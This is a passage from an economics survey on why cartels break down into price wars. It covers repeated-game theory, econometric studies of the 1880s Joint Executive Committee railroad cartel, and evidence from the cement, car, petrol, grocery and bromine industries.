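In a simple version, two partners each choose whether to work, at a cost of 0.8, and each receive 2 if their project succeeds. The project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.6 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. If both work, each earns 1 on average. A partner who stops working saves 0.8 and loses 0.6 on average, a net gain of 0.2, while the chance of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.4. To deter this, each failure has to cost each partner at least 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Since a tenth of projects fail even when both work, each partner loses at least 0.067 per period on average and earns no more than 0.933.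 Greater patience makes harsher threats possible, but it doesn't make a failure stronger evidence that a partner stopped working.

The price-setting version of Green and Porter's model has the same limitation. In the partnership, payments do not help either, because no one can tell from a failure who stopped working.

### Later theory

*The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) generalizes these results for two players who act frequently. If news arrives in sudden jumps, players can deter cheating either by shifting profit between themselves or by destroying it, as in a price war. If news arrives continuously, only shifting profit works. Firms that sell identical products and see only the market price cannot shift profit this way, so they then have no effective way to deter cheating.

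Whether news counts as continuous depends partly on how often firms act. According to *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals*, sales and prices arrive in discrete steps, so a firm that checked often enough would see at most one transaction at a time. Models that look the same in the limit can therefore have very different equilibria, depending on how the intervals shrink. The impossibility result also assumes that cheating lowers the average price without making prices more volatile. If cheating increased volatility, very large price swings would be good evidence of it even over short intervals, and collusion could survive.

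Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved their 2007 theorem for firms whose conduct depends only on past prices. They conjectured that it also holds when firms act on private information, such as knowing that they varied their own output to test a partner, but did not prove it. They also assumed that the firms receive no help from anyone who can keep secrets.

In *The Power of Communication*, Rahman (2014) showed that firms in the same kind of market, with flexible production, continuous noise and no side payments, can collude if a mediator, such as a trade association, coordinates them. In one of his schemes, the mediator secretly tells each firm how much to produce in each interval. Usually this is the firm's collusive share, but occasionally it is more or less. The mediator also keeps a secret score for each firm, which goes up or down depending on the price and the mediator's instructions to both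 firms.

If a firm follows its instructions, its score drifts neither up nor down, and the firm learns nothing about its score from the price. If it disobeys, its score tends to rise. After a block of time, say three months, the mediator reveals the instructions, and any firm whose score is above a threshold is punished. The block stays the same length however fast the firms can move, so the evidence does not deteriorate. Because a firm does not know its score, it cannot adjust its output in response partway through the block, as it would with a monthly average.

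The scheme needs very patient firms, and it cannot deter extremely small amounts of cheating unless outputs come in discrete steps or are costly to change. It also depends on the shape of the demand curve. The mediator can detect a cheating firm because the firm's extra output affects the price differently when its partner is producing more or less than usual. With a straight-line demand curve, an extra unit always lowers the price by the same amount, and Rahman notes that the method then fails. Sannikov and Skrzypacz used a straight-line demand curve in the example where they found a 1.5 percent limit.

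Communication can also help firms collude when fast reactions are not the problem. Awaya and Krishna's *On Communication and Collusion* (2016) studies Stigler's market, where firms see neither their rivals' prices nor their sales. It identifies conditions under which firms with a given degree of patience can collude almost perfectly if they exchange unverified statements, but cannot come close if they never communicate.

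## The Joint Executive Committee railroad cartel, 1880–1886

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the east coast between 1879 and 1887. Its official prices and weekly shipments survive for the 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886, a period that included several price wars. Economists have used these data to test both Green and Porter's theory, in which an unobserved fall in demand can start a price war, and Rotemberg and Saloner's, in which collusion is hardest to sustain in booms.

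### What the members could see

The cartel was legal, but the government did not enforce such agreements, known as pools. Glock explains in *Productive Railroad Cooperation* that pools helped provoke the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and the Sherman Act of 1890, which effectively banned them. According to the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a history hostile to regulation, railroad executives generally agreed by 1879 that pools could not succeed without government enforcement.

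The railroads hired Albert Fink, a railroad executive, to run the Joint Executive Committee. Ellison (2022), in a lecture at MIT, calls him the premier cartel consultant of the day. The first members were the New York Central, the Pennsylvania, and the Baltimore and Ohio. The committee set an official rate for grain, which made up 73 percent of the freight, and gave each railroad a share of the traffic leaving Chicago. It also managed compensation, through clearing arrangements, between railroads that carried more than their allotted tonnage and those that carried less.

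Fink had clerks count the loaded cars leaving Chicago, which was easy because each railroad painted its name on its cars. All the members knew the official rate, the tonnage each railroad carried, and how far that tonnage was from the railroad's agreed share. The *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* published the figures every week. The members could not see what shippers paid, so a railroad could secretly offer a rate below the official one.

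In Green and Porter's model, firms see a common price but not each other's outputs. The railroads were closer to the firms that Harrington and Skrzypacz studied, whose prices are secret but whose sales are public. A railroad that lost traffic could see which rival had gained it, so the committee could, in principle, penalize that rival without punishing everyone. In theory, the railroads therefore had less reason to fight general price wars than Green and Porter's firms do.

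Large-scale cheating also required extra cars. Ulen (1979), in *A Critique of Cartel Theory*, pointed out that a railroad that bought or rented cars would probably alert its rivals. It could instead take cars from other routes or load its own more heavily, which was harder to notice but still cost money.

The members' main competitors were ships on the Great Lakes. Mariuzzo and Walsh's 2006 working paper, *Deterministic Demand Cycles in Cartel Price Data*, describes three ways to send grain from Chicago to New York. Ships and canal boats took about three weeks and cost an average of about 15 cents per 100 pounds. A ship and then a train took ten days and cost about 18.5 cents, and a train alone took three or four days and cost about 25 cents, although these averages cover different weeks. The water routes froze between November and late April, so New York merchants stocked up on grain before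 winter. The railroads therefore knew roughly when demand would rise and fall.

### When the price wars happened

Ulen collected the weekly figures from the newspapers and used newspaper reports to mark the weeks when the railroads were breaking the agreement. Porter later estimated the price-war weeks from prices and shipments. The table gives both counts of weeks by year, calculated from figures in Mariuzzo and Walsh's *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (2013).

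| Year | Weeks in the data | War weeks, newspaper reports | War weeks, Porter's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1880 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 52 | 37 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 4 | 11 |
| 1883 | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| 1884 | 52 | 30 | 19 |
| 1885 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 (to April) | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 328 | 125 | 82 |

In both counts, most of the price warfare falls in 1881, 1884 and 1885. The first war began abruptly, when the official rate fell to 16 cents per 100 pounds after weeks between 30 and 40 cents. The lowest rate in the period was 12.5 cents, and Ellison thinks the railroads were losing money at about that level.

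The counts differ partly because the price in the data is the official rate, not the rate that shippers paid. If members secretly undercut an unchanged official rate, the newspapers might have reported a price war that does not show up in the price series. This may have happened in early 1886, when the newspapers reported nine weeks of trouble and Porter's method finds none.

In *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), a book on the eastern railroad cartels from 1870 to 1900, Paul MacAvoy had earlier tried to measure the secret discounts. Priest (2016), in *The Uncertain Welfare Effects of Railroad Competition and Railroad Regulation, 1870-1900*, counts detecting and measuring cheating among the book's main achievements.

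### Porter's test for two kinds of pricing

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether the prices came from a cartel that switched between collusion and competition, or whether changes in demand and cost alone could explain them. He began with an equation for demand:

log Q = a₀ − a₁ log p + a₂ L + u₁.

Here Q is the grain shipped in a week, p is the official rate, L is 1 when the lakes are open and 0 otherwise, and u₁ is a random shock. Because the equation uses logarithms, a₁ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which shipments fall when the price rises by 1 percent.

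For the price, Porter used the standard formula for a firm's margin:

(p − c)/p = θ/a₁,

where c is the cost of carrying one more unit. The number θ describes how the firms behave. It is 1 if they price like a monopolist and 0 if they price at cost. If n equal firms choose quantities as in Cournot's model, θ is 1/n. Porter allowed θ to take one value in cooperative weeks and a lower one in price wars. If cost depends on the amount shipped, taking logarithms gives

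log p = b₀ + b₁ log Q + b₂ I + u₂,

where I is 1 in a cooperative week and 0 in a war. Porter also allowed for differences between months and for railroads entering or leaving the market.

Price and quantity affect each other, so Porter needed a way to estimate demand and the railroads' pricing separately. He assumed that the opening of the Great Lakes to shipping shifted the demand curve but not the way the railroads set prices, and that switches between cooperation and price war changed prices but not the demand curve.

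Porter estimated the equations in two ways. He first took the newspaper reports as correct. He then treated I as hidden and assumed that every week had the same chance of being cooperative. This method finds the two price equations, and the share of weeks belonging to each, that make the observed figures most likely. It can then estimate the probability that any week was a price war.

Using the newspaper reports, Porter found that prices were about 46 percent higher in cooperative weeks. With the hidden switch, the difference was 72 percent, and the average official rate was about 28 cents in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in wars. About 28 percent of weeks were price wars. (The table's 82 weeks are 25 percent, because it comes from a later calculation.)

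Porter estimated the elasticity of demand at 0.8. At that elasticity, a price 72 percent higher would cut shipments by about 35 percent, so cooperation would raise the railroads' revenue by about 11.5 percent. Profits would rise much more, because the railroads would also avoid the cost of carrying the extra grain. In Mariuzzo and Walsh's reproduction of Porter's estimates, the opening of the lakes also reduced rail shipments by about 35 percent at a given price.

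The hypothesis that the cartel never switched between collusion and price wars fits the data far worse, and Porter rejected it. The hidden switch accounts for 86 percent of the variation in prices, compared with 32 percent for the newspaper reports. Some of this improvement comes from the method itself, which assigns weeks to price wars largely on the basis of their low prices. The method also assumes that the random shocks are normally distributed. Without such an assumption, a single type of pricing with unusual shocks could produce the same figures as two types.

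Mariuzzo and Walsh found support for Porter's dating in the Aldrich Report, an 1893 Senate document that lists the rate all the railroads were trying to charge. The cartel's official rate matched it in 251 of the 328 weeks, and these were nearly the same weeks that Porter's method classes as cooperative. This does not fully confirm his dating, since both series come from published rates and neither would show secret discounts.

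Calculating θ from Porter's estimates requires an assumption about pricing during price wars. If the railroads then charged a price equal to marginal cost, θ in cooperative weeks was 0.8 × (1 − e^−0.545), or 0.336. This is close to the one-third that Cournot's model gives for three equal firms. By this estimate, the railroads earned about as much in cooperative weeks as three equal firms would earn by choosing quantities without a cartel.

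The estimated elasticity of 0.8 is inconsistent with a cartel maximising its joint profit. When the elasticity is below 1, a cartel can raise its price to earn more revenue, and it also saves money because it carries less grain. Either these railroads were far from full collusion or the estimate was too low.

### Ellison's re-analysis

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, thought that Porter had tested only part of Green and Porter's theory. The theory also implies that a price war lasts for several consecutive weeks and begins after something that looks like cheating. Porter's method cannot test either implication because it treats whether there is a war in a given week as independent of the week before.

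Ellison made two main changes to the model. He let demand shocks persist, so that an unusually busy week tended to precede another busy week. He also let the chance of cooperation next week depend on whether the railroads were cooperating now and on other evidence they had.

| | Porter | Ellison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand shocks | Independent from week to week | Persist from week to week |
| Chance of cooperation next week | Always the same | Depends on this week |
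| Elasticity of demand | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Price in cooperative weeks compared with wars | 72% higher | About 80% higher |
| θ in cooperative weeks, if war prices equal cost | 0.336 | About 0.85 |

The higher elasticity removes the puzzle. If the war price of 16 cents equaled cost, a monopolist facing an elasticity of 1.8 would charge 36 cents. At 28 cents, the railroads would earn about 94 percent of the monopolist's profit. Porter's work on the best trigger price also suggests that a cartel would set its price somewhat below the monopoly level.

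Other studies have not reproduced the higher elasticity. When Mariuzzo and Walsh repeated Porter's calculations with different measures of cartel stability and with controls for the year, their estimates ran from 0.63 to 0.93. These estimates do not allow for persistent shocks, so they do not directly contradict Ellison's. But his method relies more on short-run changes, and shippers who can store grain may send more in a low-price week and less in others. In that case, an elasticity of 1.8 would overstate how much traffic the railroads lost by keeping prices high for months.

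Ellison's evidence on the length of the wars is stronger. By his estimates, a cooperative week had about a 97 percent chance of being followed by another, while a week of war had only a 7 percent chance of being followed by cooperation. These figures imply that cooperation lasted about 38 weeks on average and a war about 14. His count of 8 to 11 wars in the data suggests that the average war was slightly shorter, at 8 to 11 weeks. If weeks were independent, as Porter assumed, a typical war would last less than two weeks.

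### What set off the wars

Ellison tested several events that could have made the railroads suspicious. He checked whether price wars were more likely after one railroad carried an unusually large share of the traffic, after one carried an unusually small share, or after an unexpected change in total demand. Some of his measures compared each railroad's share with its average over the previous 12 weeks, allowing for how much that share normally varied. Another compared the shares with the cartel's quotas.

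He found that an unusually large share for one railroad made a war more likely, but the result was only marginally significant. Unexpected changes in demand also seemed to matter, but his accounts differ on how. His lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, attribute wars to unexpectedly low demand, while in the lecture he said that high demand made them more likely. Low demand triggers wars in Green and Porter's model, where firms watch the price. The members of this cartel watched shipments, and secret discounts would have attracted extra traffic, so high demand would have been more suspicious.

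Ellison concluded that these signals had too little effect on the chance of a war to deter cheating. In his lecture, he compared a gain of 10 percent in market share with a rise of only a few percent in the probability of a war. A rough calculation suggests that the gain and the expected loss are closer than these figures make them seem. His estimates of how long wars lasted imply that starting one cost a railroad about ten weeks of cooperative profit, assuming it earned nothing during the war. If a railroad with a third of the traffic gained ten percentage points of market share, its profit that week would rise by at most 30 percent. A rise of about three percentage points in the chance of a war would cancel that gain.

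Ellison offers several explanations for the weak signals. Fink may have been too slow to start wars, in which case members had good reason to cheat. Fink may also have used a better signal that Ellison's variables only partly captured. Or the wars may have begun a week or more before the official rate fell, so Ellison looked for the signal in the wrong week. He now wishes he had estimated the model by assuming that the punishments were strong enough to deter cheating, then looking for the signal that would make this true.

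Ellison looked for secret discounts, which would make shipments unusually high for the official rate. He added to his model a hidden state in which demand was higher than normal, and found some evidence of such periods. This supports the view that members cheated, but other causes of unusually high demand could produce the same pattern.

Rotemberg and Saloner had cited these railroads as support for their theory of price wars during booms. Ellison found little evidence that margins were lower or wars more frequent when demand was temporarily high. In his abstract, he claims only "some support" for Green and Porter's theory.

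### Forecasting errors in the grain market

Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) measured demand shocks with data from outside the railroads, using corn prices that newspapers reported for Chicago and New York. These included futures prices, at which traders agree to buy or sell corn for later delivery. The gap between the New York futures price and the current Chicago price is an estimate of the transport cost that traders expected. It averaged 21 cents per 100 pounds and moved closely with the charge for the lake and canal route.

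To measure surprises, they compared the price that traders had expected in New York with the actual price. If traders expected corn to cost $1.10 per 100 pounds and it then cost $1.20, the forecast error was 10 cents. The standard deviation of these errors was 5.8 cents, almost a quarter of the average official railroad rate.

Mariuzzo and Walsh concluded that these errors, rather than unusual movements in market shares, set off the cartel's unstable periods. In their explanation, an unexpected rise in New York prices meant that the railroads should have shipped more grain at higher rates. Since members could not see each other's actual prices, such a surprise might lead them to a temporary price war. Their 2006 working paper had instead attributed the wars to an outside shock in the opposite direction, unusually low charges on the lakes, which would have reduced demand for the railroads.

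Another difficulty is that newspapers published grain prices, so the members could see these surprises themselves. A well-designed cartel would allow for any shock that everyone can observe and react only to changes in traffic that the shock did not explain. If wars did follow public forecast errors, perhaps the members could not work out how much a surprise in the corn market should have changed their traffic, or perhaps the shock upset the cartel for reasons unrelated to suspicion of cheating.

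### Price cuts before the lakes reopened

The cartel also faced a predictable fall in demand each spring, when the ice melted and ships returned. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* (1994), modelled a cartel that expects a large and permanent fall in demand. As the fall approaches, members have less future profit to lose by cheating, and the monopoly price becomes unsustainable. The cartel may then do best to lower its official rate before demand drops.

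Lobato and Walsh found this pattern in the winter data. The number of weeks left until the lakes opened helped explain when the cartel lowered its rate. Unexpected demand shocks and the entry of new railroads also mattered. Lobato and Walsh had too few observations to explain the price cuts that happened while the lakes were open.

Mariuzzo and Walsh extended the idea to the whole year. After allowing for current demand, they found that the cartel's margins were higher when it expected demand to grow and lower when it expected demand to fall. This matches Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory, in which collusion is hardest when demand is about to fall. Ellison had found no such seasonal effect on pricing.

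The incentive constraint seems too weak to explain the spring price cuts, however. Suppose that three railroads share the traffic equally, a railroad that cheats can take all of it for one week, and the opening of the lakes permanently reduces profit by 35 percent. In the last week of winter, the discount factor needed to deter cheating rises from 0.67 to 0.75, so a railroad would cheat only if it valued next week's profit at less than three-quarters of this week's. Slower detection would tighten the constraint, but these railroads received traffic figures weekly.

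A simpler explanation is that shippers could wait. In April, a merchant with grain in a New York warehouse could refuse a high railroad rate because cheap transport by water was only weeks away. In January, he had to pay the rate or run down his stocks. Mariuzzo and Walsh also mention this loss of bargaining power. Railroad rates varied between winter and summer in 1878 and 1879, before the committee began its work, which suggests that the seasonal pattern did not depend on this cartel.

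### Punishments, misread signals or quarrels over shares

Several kinds of conflict could produce the pattern that Porter and Ellison found, in which a long spell of low prices is followed by a return to high ones. Members might have planned the wars as punishments. They might have caught a member cheating, matched its price for a while and then made peace. Or they might have fought over the size of their quotas until they reached a new agreement.

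Before Green and Porter published their theory, Ulen knew of several cartels that had caught a member cheating, matched its price for a time and then returned together to the monopoly price. He argued that members might expect occasional cheating and still prefer to restore the cartel each time. He quoted John Murray Forbes, president of another railroad, the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy, as saying, "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition."

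The official rate, which Fink announced, fell during the wars, so the committee openly acknowledged that the high price was suspended. This gives some support to the idea of an organised response, but the committee could have either planned the cut or just recognised that nobody was charging the old rate any more.

The small number of wars makes it hard to identify which signals triggered them. Suppose that there were nine wars in 236 cooperative weeks, and that a suspicious signal appeared in 24 of those weeks. If the signal had no effect, two or more wars would still follow it by chance 23 percent of the time. If it tripled the chance of a war, fewer than two would follow it 22 percent of the time. A researcher who called the signal a trigger whenever two or more wars followed it would be wrong almost a quarter of the time in either case. Better statistical methods help only a little, because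 they don't increase the number of wars.

The timing of entry suggests that disputes over shares mattered, at least in the later years. A new member needs a quota, and the existing members have to give up traffic to provide it. The Grand Trunk opened a new line in July 1880, and the first long war came the following year. The Chicago and Atlantic entered in June 1883. Newspapers reported trouble in 22 percent of weeks from 1880 to 1883 and in 66 percent from 1884 until April 1886. By Porter's method, the share of weeks at war also rose, from 18 to 38 percent.

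This evidence is circumstantial and comes from two entries, and 1883 was mostly peaceful. Neither Ellison nor Mariuzzo and Walsh found strong evidence that unusual market shares started price wars. Quarrels over quotas could still have started them, because a railroad can demand a larger share without first carrying more grain than usual.

The railroads' finances may also have weakened the cartel. In *The JEC Revisited*, Grossman and Gjerde describe frequent breakdowns and repeated attempts to negotiate a new agreement. They argue that heavy debts made the members less likely to keep to a stable agreement. A firm that may go bankrupt has a lower discount factor because it may not survive to collect future profits.

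They compare the railroads with the express companies, which carried parcels by rail. The express companies were all creditors, and their cartel did not break down in the same period. But the two cartels differed in other ways. Grossman (1996), in *The Dynamics of a Stable Cartel*, attributes the express cartel's stability to a shared distribution network that lowered its members' costs, so they could undercut an entrant or a departing member and even bankrupt it in a price war. The grain railroads had no comparable advantage over a member that left, since each had its own line to the coast.

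The best-supported finding is that the cartel repeatedly abandoned its high price and restored it weeks or months later. The evidence that bad luck started the price wars is much weaker, because studies disagree about which shock was responsible and even about its direction. Disputes over quotas may explain the later wars better, but no one has tested that explanation as thoroughly. Porter's and Ellison's models cannot show whether the members had agreed in advance to fight price wars. Fink would have known, but he organised cartels for a living and did not publish his methods.

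## Booms, slumps and price wars in other industries

The railroad cartel fought only about ten price wars, and economists still disagree about what caused them. Studies of other industries provide more cases, and some also provide evidence on costs or on what the firms were thinking. They can help show whether prices fall relative to costs after unforeseen slumps, as Green and Porter's theory implies, or during booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner's implies.

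### Cement prices and the trouble with measured margins

F. M. Scherer's industrial economics textbook singled out cement as an industry whose cartels repeatedly broke up in recessions. Rotemberg and Saloner tested this claim with yearly American data from 1947 to 1981. When the economy grew one percentage point faster, the price of cement relative to other producer prices grew about 0.45 points more slowly. The relative price rose in the recession years 1954 and 1958 and fell in the boom years 1955 and 1959.

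This is the opposite of what Scherer's account implies, but it does not show that cement makers colluded less in booms. The calculation includes no measure of their costs. The effect nearly doubles, to between 0.8 and 0.9 points, if the price of cement is compared with the price of construction materials, so some of the movement may come from the prices used for comparison. A cement maker that rarely changed its list price would produce the same pattern, because other prices rise faster in a boom. Rotemberg and Saloner admitted that their equation might omit something important, such as the industry's capacity, though they doubted that firms built enough new capacity in a boom to exceed the growth in demand.

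Economists usually measure the margin between price and cost by subtracting payroll and materials from sales and dividing the result by sales. This measure can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a factory sells its product at 10, spends 6 per unit on wages and materials, and pays another 200 in salaries however much it produces. If it sells 100 units, its measured margin is 20 percent. If it then sells 200 units at 9.50, the measured margin rises to 26 percent, although the gap between the price and the cost of another unit has narrowed from 4 to 3.50.

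Scherer had concluded from earlier studies that margins in concentrated industries fall less in slumps than margins elsewhere, and rise less in booms. Rotemberg and Saloner took the smaller rise in booms as a sign of price cutting. For a second test, they checked whether hourly wages rose relative to the industry's prices when employment was high in 20 manufacturing industries from 1947 to 1978. Such a rise may mean that firms were cutting prices relative to costs in good times. Wages rose in this way in seven of the ten more concentrated industries and in three of the ten less concentrated ones. A split at least this uneven in that direction would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. Car makers fit the pattern, but tobacco, one of the most concentrated industries, had the strongest opposite pattern of all 20.

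### The 1955 car price war

The most closely studied single episode is from the American car industry. The table uses figures from Bresnahan's *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987). The table's years are model years, which begin in the previous autumn.

| Model year | Cars produced (millions) | Car prices relative to consumer prices | Disposable income per head (1957 dollars) |
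| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1953 | 6.13 | 1.01 | 1,623 |
| 1954 | 5.51 | 0.99 | 1,609 |
| 1955 | 7.94 | 0.95 | 1,659 |
| 1956 | 5.80 | 0.97 | 1,717 |

Car production rose by 44 percent in 1955 and fell by 27 percent in 1956, even though incomes kept growing. Researchers studying car demand had struggled to explain this, and Bresnahan asked whether the manufacturers had competed harder for one year.

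He could not see their costs, so he relied on the fact that competition affects the prices of some cars more than others. In his model, cars differ in quality and buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality, so each car competes only with its nearest neighbors on the quality scale. If firms compete, a car sells at close to cost when a rival makes a very similar one, but if they collude, its price hardly depends on who makes the similar car.

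For example, suppose two cars of quality 1 and 1.1 cost nothing to make, and buyers' valuations of a unit of quality are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If two competing firms each sold one of the cars, the better car would sell for about 0.065. If the other car had a quality of 0.5 instead of 1, the better one would sell for 0.34. Colluding firms would charge 0.55 for it in both cases.

Bresnahan found that collusion fitted the prices and sales of 1954 and 1956, and that competition fitted those of 1955. Rotemberg and Saloner cited an earlier version of this result and noted that the economy shrank by 1 percent in 1954, grew by 7 percent in 1955 and grew by 2 percent in 1956.

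The result depends on strong assumptions about buyers. Rapson, in *Tacit collusion in the 1950's automobile industry?*, rebuilt the data and estimated a model that lets buyers switch between cars more freely. He could not reject competition in favor of collusion in any of the three years. This leaves open whether there was any collusion to break down in 1955, though it does not prove that the firms always competed.

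Even if there was a price war, it is hard to say which theory it supports. High car sales are poor evidence of a boom, because low prices also raise sales. But prices fell by only about 4 percent, which seems too little to raise production by 44 percent unless many buyers brought their purchases forward. Bresnahan accepted that stronger demand accounted for part of the increase. This favors Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, but Green and Porter's could also explain the episode. Production had fallen by 10 percent in 1954, and a price war set off by those poor sales might well have shown up in the figures for 1955.

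### Tests across many industries

Studying many industries at once avoids the weakness of relying on a single episode. Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen (1987), in *Oligopoly Supergames*, followed a panel of industries over time and compared the predictions of two theories of repeated competition. On average, margins were closer to the one-shot Cournot level than to the monopoly level. The study found little sign of price wars in either recessions or booms. Prices moved more strongly against the business cycle in high-margin industries than in the others.

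The last result favors Rotemberg and Saloner, since a cartel that lowers its agreed price in booms need not have any price wars. The finding on margins, however, does not show that most industries had little collusion that could break down. Genesove and Mullin point out that an average can hide large changes in behavior. An industry that spent half its time in perfect competition and half in perfect collusion would have an average Porter's θ of 0.5, the same as two firms in Cournot's model, although it would never behave like them.

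### Petrol stations and supermarkets

A sharper test, which bears on Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory, separates current from expected demand. Petrol suits this test because its demand follows a regular seasonal pattern and its wholesale price is public.

In *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Borenstein and Shepard (1996) studied 43 American cities over 72 months. After allowing for current demand and costs, they found that margins were higher when demand was likely to rise in the next month and lower when costs were likely to rise. In a 1993 version with 59 cities, they estimated that a 10 percent increase in expected demand raised the current margin by about 3.7 percent, and that a 10 percent increase in the expected wholesale price lowered it by the same amount. These effects are small for drivers, since 3.7 percent of a 10-cent margin is less than half a cent.

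Colluding stations would behave like this, because they have more to lose by starting a price war just before a profitable month. But stations might also think ahead for other reasons, such as holding stocks of fuel, although Borenstein and Shepard found that stocks did not explain the pattern.

Habit is another possible explanation. If drivers tend to return to the same station, a low price today also brings in sales next month. MacKay and Remer (2019) developed a model of this effect and applied it to petrol stations. They warn that researchers who leave the effect out of their models will mistake it for a difference in how hard firms compete. However, the simplest version of this explanation predicts that a station expecting a busy summer will cut its price in spring to win regular customers, which is the opposite of what Borenstein and Shepard found. They also concluded that customer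 loyalty did not explain their results.

The cost result may be less secure. Pump prices often lag wholesale prices, so margins are thin while wholesale prices are rising. If recent increases also lead firms to expect further ones, thin margins and expected cost increases will appear together even without collusion. The demand result does not have this problem, so it is better evidence for the theory.

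In a 2003 paper, Judith Chevalier, Anil Kashyap and Peter Rossi examined more than seven years of prices at a large Chicago supermarket chain. Prices tended to fall when seasonal demand for a product peaked, mainly because the chain accepted a smaller margin. This pattern fits Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of collusion, but Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi thought competition for shoppers explained it better. A store can advertise low prices on items that many people plan to buy and earn its profit on the rest of their shopping.

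Tuna sells especially well during Lent, when shoppers are not buying more groceries in general, so colluding chains would have little extra reason to cheat then. Yet the price of tuna fell. Aviv Nevo and Konstantinos Hatzitaskos later argued that much of the fall in the average price during such peaks came from shoppers choosing cheaper brands. They also thought that changes in shoppers' price sensitivity fitted the remaining price cuts better than advertising did. On either account, prices can fall without a cartel when demand peaks.

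### Six price wars in the bromine industry

Unlike price data alone, letters and contracts can show why firms cut their prices. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein (1996) used such records to study bromine producers from 1885 to 1914, when the chemical was sold mainly as an ingredient in sedatives.

About a dozen small salt makers near the Ohio River originally produced all of America's bromine. They sold it through a pool to two distributors, Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman, who had agreed with a German cartel that each side would stay out of the other's market. In the 1890s Herbert Dow entered with a cheaper process. His company never joined the pool, but for years it sold a limited amount to the same two distributors.

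The industry colluded about 80 percent of the time and had six price wars. Levenstein attributes two to monitoring and the other four to bargaining over the terms of the agreement.

| Price war | Weeks | Total fall in price | What started it | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1886–87 | 22 | 6% | German producers tried to force the Americans out of Europe | Bargaining |
| 1888 | 12 | 4% | The Germans believed that American firms were exporting to Europe | Monitoring |
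| 1891–92 | 82 | 39% | The pool expired, and its members disputed the new terms | Bargaining |
| 1902 | 6 | 43% | Dow signed contracts with new distributors | Monitoring |
| 1903 | 21 | 0% | Dow raised its price, and the pool's distributors refused to follow | Bargaining |
| 1905–08 | 201 | 57% | The Germans retaliated against Dow's sales in Europe | Bargaining |

The price wars of 1888 and 1902 look like false alarms. In 1888, customers outside the agreement may have resold American bromides abroad. In 1902, Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman assumed that Dow's new distributors would undercut them, so they cut their own prices. Levenstein concludes that nobody had meant to break the agreement either time. The firms stopped fighting once they had reassured each other in writing, whereas in Green and Porter's model a price war lasts for a fixed time.

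Levenstein describes the monitoring wars as short and mild. The two wars were short, together lasting 18 of the 344 weeks of price war, but only one of them supports the claim that they were mild. In the other, in 1902, the price fell further than in the 82-week fight of 1891–92.

The longest war is hard to classify. In 1902 Dow promised the Germans not to export to Europe, but it soon began doing so in secret. In 1905 the Germans offered bromides in New York at half the going price. This was retaliation for cheating, but by then nobody doubted what Dow was doing, and both sides were fighting for a better position in the next agreement. Dow learned during the war that the Germans expected any truce to let a firm keep the market share it had shown it could win in the fight. That rule rewards deep price cuts, which may explain why the war lasted almost four years.

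Threats of price wars did more to support the agreement than the wars themselves. Dow's company agreed to a limit of 200,000 pounds a year, although it could produce more than 350,000. Its managers accepted this mainly because they believed the distributors had stockpiled 800,000 pounds and would put it on the market. One of them wrote that if the stocks were that large, "we would be ruined".

None of the causes Levenstein lists for the start of the wars was a boom or a slump, but her statistical tests would not have revealed this. In *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion* (1997), she tested whether the chance of a war depended only on whether the firms had been fighting in the previous period, as a simple monitoring theory predicts. The data did not contradict that theory, but six wars are too few to rule out much, and the letters show that four of them were mainly about something other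 than monitoring.

### How slumps can weaken cartels without false alarms

Levenstein also draws on Naomi Lamoreaux's history of American industry around 1900, which contains better evidence for the traditional belief that slumps break up cartels. Makers of wire nails and newsprint had borrowed heavily to build large plants. When demand fell, many of them raised output to keep their plants running at capacity, and pools could not stop them. Debt made these firms impatient, as it may have made the railroads, so a slump could violate the incentive constraint even if everyone could see who was cheating.

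After a wave of mergers created a dominant firm in several of these industries, their price wars changed. When the dominant firm's sales fell below a critical level, usually because demand had weakened, it cut prices sharply, and high prices soon returned. International Paper did this in 1905. This pattern is close to Green and Porter's theory, except that one firm decided when to start a price war.

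But even in a slump, firms may fight over strategy rather than cheat. Illinois Steel kept to the steel rail pool through the depression of the early 1890s, then openly slashed its price in 1896. It thought the pool was charging too much and that lower prices would bring in enough new orders to raise everyone's profits. The other members had to change their policy.

### How far the question is settled

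The way cartels are discovered can bias the evidence on slumps. *Detecting Cartels* (2005) describes how authorities learned of the lysine cartel when a participant at Archer Daniels Midland came forward in exchange for immunity. If insiders are more likely to come forward when profits are poor or members are quarrelling, evidence from prosecuted cartels will overstate the danger that slumps pose to collusion. Cartels that operated openly, such as the railroads and the early bromine pools, mostly avoid this bias, but they are few and old.

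Low prices in a boom are also ambiguous, since they may be a planned cut of the kind Rotemberg and Saloner described or a real price war. The timing of the price recovery may help to tell the two apart. A planned cut should end when demand returns to normal, whereas a punishment in Green and Porter's model lasts for a set period regardless of demand. Yearly figures, like those for cement and cars, are too coarse for this test.

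Economists have not settled whether booms or slumps do more to destabilize cartels, and there is probably no general answer. The most convincing pattern is that margins are higher when firms expect demand to grow, which appears in the petrol data and in some studies of the railroads. Prices often fall relative to costs or to other prices when demand is high, but the supermarket evidence shows that this can happen without collusion. Slumps seem most dangerous to cartels whose members are deep in debt. Evidence that an unforeseen fall in demand sets off a planned price war is limited to a few cases, and in bromine, the industry with the best records, firms fought mostly over how to divide the gains from collusion.

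## Laboratory experiments and pricing algorithms

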